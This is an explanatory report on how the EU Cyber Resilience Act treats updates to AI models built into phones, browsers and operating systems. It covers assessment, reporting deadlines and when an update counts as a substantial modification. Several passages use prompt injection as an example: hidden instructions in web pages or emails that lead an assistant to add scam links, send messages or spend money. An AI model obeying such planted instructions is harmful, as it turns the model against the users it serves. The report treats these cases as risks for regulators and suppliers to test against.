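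Outside assessment under the Act concerns cybersecurity, so it would not establish whether a model summarises emails well. The assessment takes place before the product first goes on sale, and later updates need a new one only if they substantially modify the product. The manufacturer should tell the outside body about any modification that might be substantial.

### Standards and dates

The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for about 41 standards to support the Act, and they are late. A draft amendment in July 2026 moved the deadline for the two core standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, to 31 October 2026 and the deadline for product standards to 31 December. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first publication to 18 November.

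Product standards are further from completion. *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, reports that the standards body ETSI finished 17 final drafts in August, for products such as password managers and smart home assistants. The series probably also covers browsers and operating systems. National consultations on some of the drafts ran until mid-November. ETSI must then address the comments and approve and publish each standard, so it will probably miss the December deadline for some of them. A browser maker cannot rely on a published standard to assess its own product until the Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal.

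If the relevant standards are not ready by 11 December 2027, Microsoft and Google would generally need outside bodies to assess Windows and Chrome. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the rules for appointing these bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* advises manufacturers to book assessments early because the bodies have limited capacity.

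### Reporting attacks and failures

Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker compromising a manufacturer's channel for releasing security updates. If someone used a stolen signing key to send out an altered model, the supplier would therefore have to report it. Both duties also cover products already on the market.

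The National Law Review's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the event.
- A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
- The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.
- The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

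The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. When ENISA's reporting platform opened, it had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). A manufacturer therefore needs its own records to prove that it met the 24-hour deadline.

Good-faith research does not by itself require a report, so Apple would not have had to report the Core ML experiment. But a failure without an attacker may well have to be reported. The early warning for a severe incident must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, which implies that some severe incidents are accidents. An update that crashed millions of computers, as CrowdStrike's did, would probably qualify because it made important functions unavailable, while one that only made a model's summaries worse probably would not.

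Outsiders will see little of this. Manufacturers must inform affected users, but the Act does not require them to publish the full reports.

### When an update makes a new product

A substantial modification is a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The modified product counts as new and may need another conformity assessment, which can focus on the changed parts and reuse earlier tests for the rest.

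Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer deciding whether an update is substantial should ask whether it creates new ways to attack the product, or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. The size of the change does not matter. An update is not substantial if the original risk assessment already covered the added risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes a similar test from the final guidance, which the Commission approved on 27 July 2026. The final guidance is not binding, and applies only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

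The guidance does not discuss model weights. The three cases below apply the examples in the March draft, which mostly concern ordinary programs.

#### New weights that fix a security flaw

A web page might contain a hidden instruction that makes a browser's summariser add a link to a scam site. If the supplier retrains the model to ignore such instructions, the result is a security update because it removes a weakness that attackers can exploit. Such an update is usually not a substantial modification. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, allow a security update to change a product's functions or performance without becoming one, if the only purpose is to reduce risk. The update would therefore not count as a substantial modification just because it made the summaries slightly worse.

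The recitals add that such updates usually involve only minor adjustments to source code. Retraining can change every weight, so the supplier would have to test the new model for weaknesses that the old one lacked.

A security update can still be a substantial modification if it creates new or greater risks. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance mentions updates that greatly alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can reach. The draft guidance gives the example of a program that stops encrypting files on the user's device and sends them to the manufacturer's server instead. Moving a summariser from the phone to a server would probably count for the same reason, even if the supplier did it to fix a flaw.

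#### New weights that write better

An update that improves only the writing is a functionality update, but probably not a substantial modification, because it adds no new way to attack the product and leaves its purpose unchanged. The draft similarly treats a faster memory chip in a server as an ordinary repair if the server's performance stays within the use the manufacturer assessed.

A writing test cannot establish that the risk is unchanged, however. Suppose the supplier tries 200 hidden instructions on each model. The old model obeys 10 and the new one obeys 24:

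10 ÷ 200 = 5%

24 ÷ 200 = 12%

Attackers would succeed more than twice as often against the model that writes better. If the models were equally resistant, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Unless the original risk assessment covered the higher success rate, the update could be a substantial modification, though the guidance sets no numerical threshold.

Microsoft's move from Phi Silica to Aion Instruct would be a good time for such a test. The new model accepts prompts about nine times as long, which leaves more room to hide an instruction in a document.

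#### New weights that let an assistant act in other apps

An update is not a security update if it lets an assistant that could only write messages also send them, change calendar entries and make purchases. The closest example in the Commission's draft is a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines, but can adjust and restart them after an update. The Commission treats that update as a substantial modification. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a vendor's summary, reports a similar Commission example of a smart TV that gains control of other devices in the home.

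An update that lets an assistant act as well as draft text is probably a substantial modification unless the supplier had planned for it, because it increases risk. A hidden instruction in an email could previously spoil a draft, but now it could make the assistant send a message or spend money. The argument that the update changes the product's purpose is weaker, because a supplier could reply that a phone or operating system already has a very broad purpose.

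In another example, the draft applies that exception to a factory monitoring system that ships with automatic controls turned off. Because the manufacturer has already assessed the controls' risks and built safeguards, turning them on later is not a substantial modification. An assistant's supplier could do the same if it had assessed the particular risks and added protections. A vague statement that the assistant may gain new abilities should not be enough. The Act does not require suppliers to publish their risk assessments, so an outsider could not check what the supplier had foreseen.

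If the update is substantial, the phone's manufacturer can still carry out the new assessment itself, but Microsoft might need an outside body to assess the same assistant in Windows. A substantial modification after 11 December 2027 also brings products sold before that date under the full rules, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

### When lower reliability is a security matter

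The Act does not settle whether a drop in a model's reliability is a cybersecurity problem. Its recitals confine it to cybersecurity and leave other safety risks to other EU laws, including the general product safety law. A genuine update that makes a model write duller birthday greetings is plainly outside the Act. An update that makes it garble a doctor's instructions is probably outside too, since no attacker has exploited the mistake.

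A scam detector is a harder case. Suppose a genuine update lowers the share of scam messages it catches from 90% to 80%, so that 200 of every 1,000 get through instead of 100. This loss is better read as a cybersecurity matter, because the detector exists to protect the user from attackers and the European Commission's draft lists "weakening existing safeguards" among the ways an update can increase risk. A supplier could still argue that the phone itself remains secure and that the detector has only become less accurate, and no court has decided the point.

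On this reading, reliability matters when an attacker can exploit the errors. Suppliers would need to check for negative flips in scam detectors and in any model that decides whether an assistant may act, but not in ordinary writing tools.

### How the AI Act applies to the same update

The EU AI Act sets accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, a high-risk system that meets that Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The supplier must still show separately that the system is accurate enough.

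The AI Act has its own test for substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study, distinguishes changes that affect a high-risk system's compliance from changes to its purpose. A loss of accuracy could affect compliance even if no attacker caused it. Changes that the supplier planned in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which is similar to the FDA's use of change control plans for medical devices.

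This could cause trouble for apps that use a shared system model. Suppose a recruitment app ranks applicants with the phone's built-in language model, and a system update replaces that model. The app's developer would be responsible for the accuracy of the rankings but could not keep the old model under Apple's current rules. The developer would have to retest the app immediately, suspend the rankings or include a separate model in the app. A separate model seems the only sensible choice for something as important as hiring.

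Most writing assistants and photo tools are not high-risk, so the accuracy rules will not apply to them. Lupa.cz reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines and toys. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover how the two laws relate, though later guidance may.

### Objections from industry and civil society

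Industry's main concern about updates was that companies would need legal advice for each one. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, asked in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) that security updates alone should not count as substantial modifications by default, and that other upgrades should count only if they create new risks. The Commission has largely accepted this, except that a feature update can also count because it changes the product's purpose. It still expects manufacturers to judge each case. For a model with monthly releases, a fixed set of security tests would keep these assessments manageable.

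Other critics doubt that companies can be ready in time. Lupa.cz suggests that the Act may need to be postponed, as the AI Act was, because companies must prepare before the standards exist. So far the Commission has proposed moving the deadlines for the standards but not the date the Act applies. Until the standards exist, companies can work from the Act's requirements, but a browser maker cannot know whether it will need an outside body to assess its browser.

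The 24-hour deadline has also drawn criticism. Ilkka Turunen of Sonatype, which sells tools for tracking software components, said in ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act* that many organisations do not know enough about what their products contain. However, the early warning needs little detail, and the 24 hours start only once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. A supplier that already records the version and hash of every model should be able to meet the deadline. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

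Civil-society groups objected to the same deadline for a different reason. In an open letter in October 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and dozens of security experts warned that governments would receive details of unfixed flaws. Governments could use these details for surveillance, or attackers could steal them. The final Act requires vulnerability reports only for flaws that attackers are already using, and lets authorities delay passing on a report in some cases. The detailed rules for such delays, adopted in December 2025, met no objection from the Council or Parliament, according to minutes of a European Commission expert group. These limits reduce the danger, but the reporting platform will still hold information valuable to attackers.
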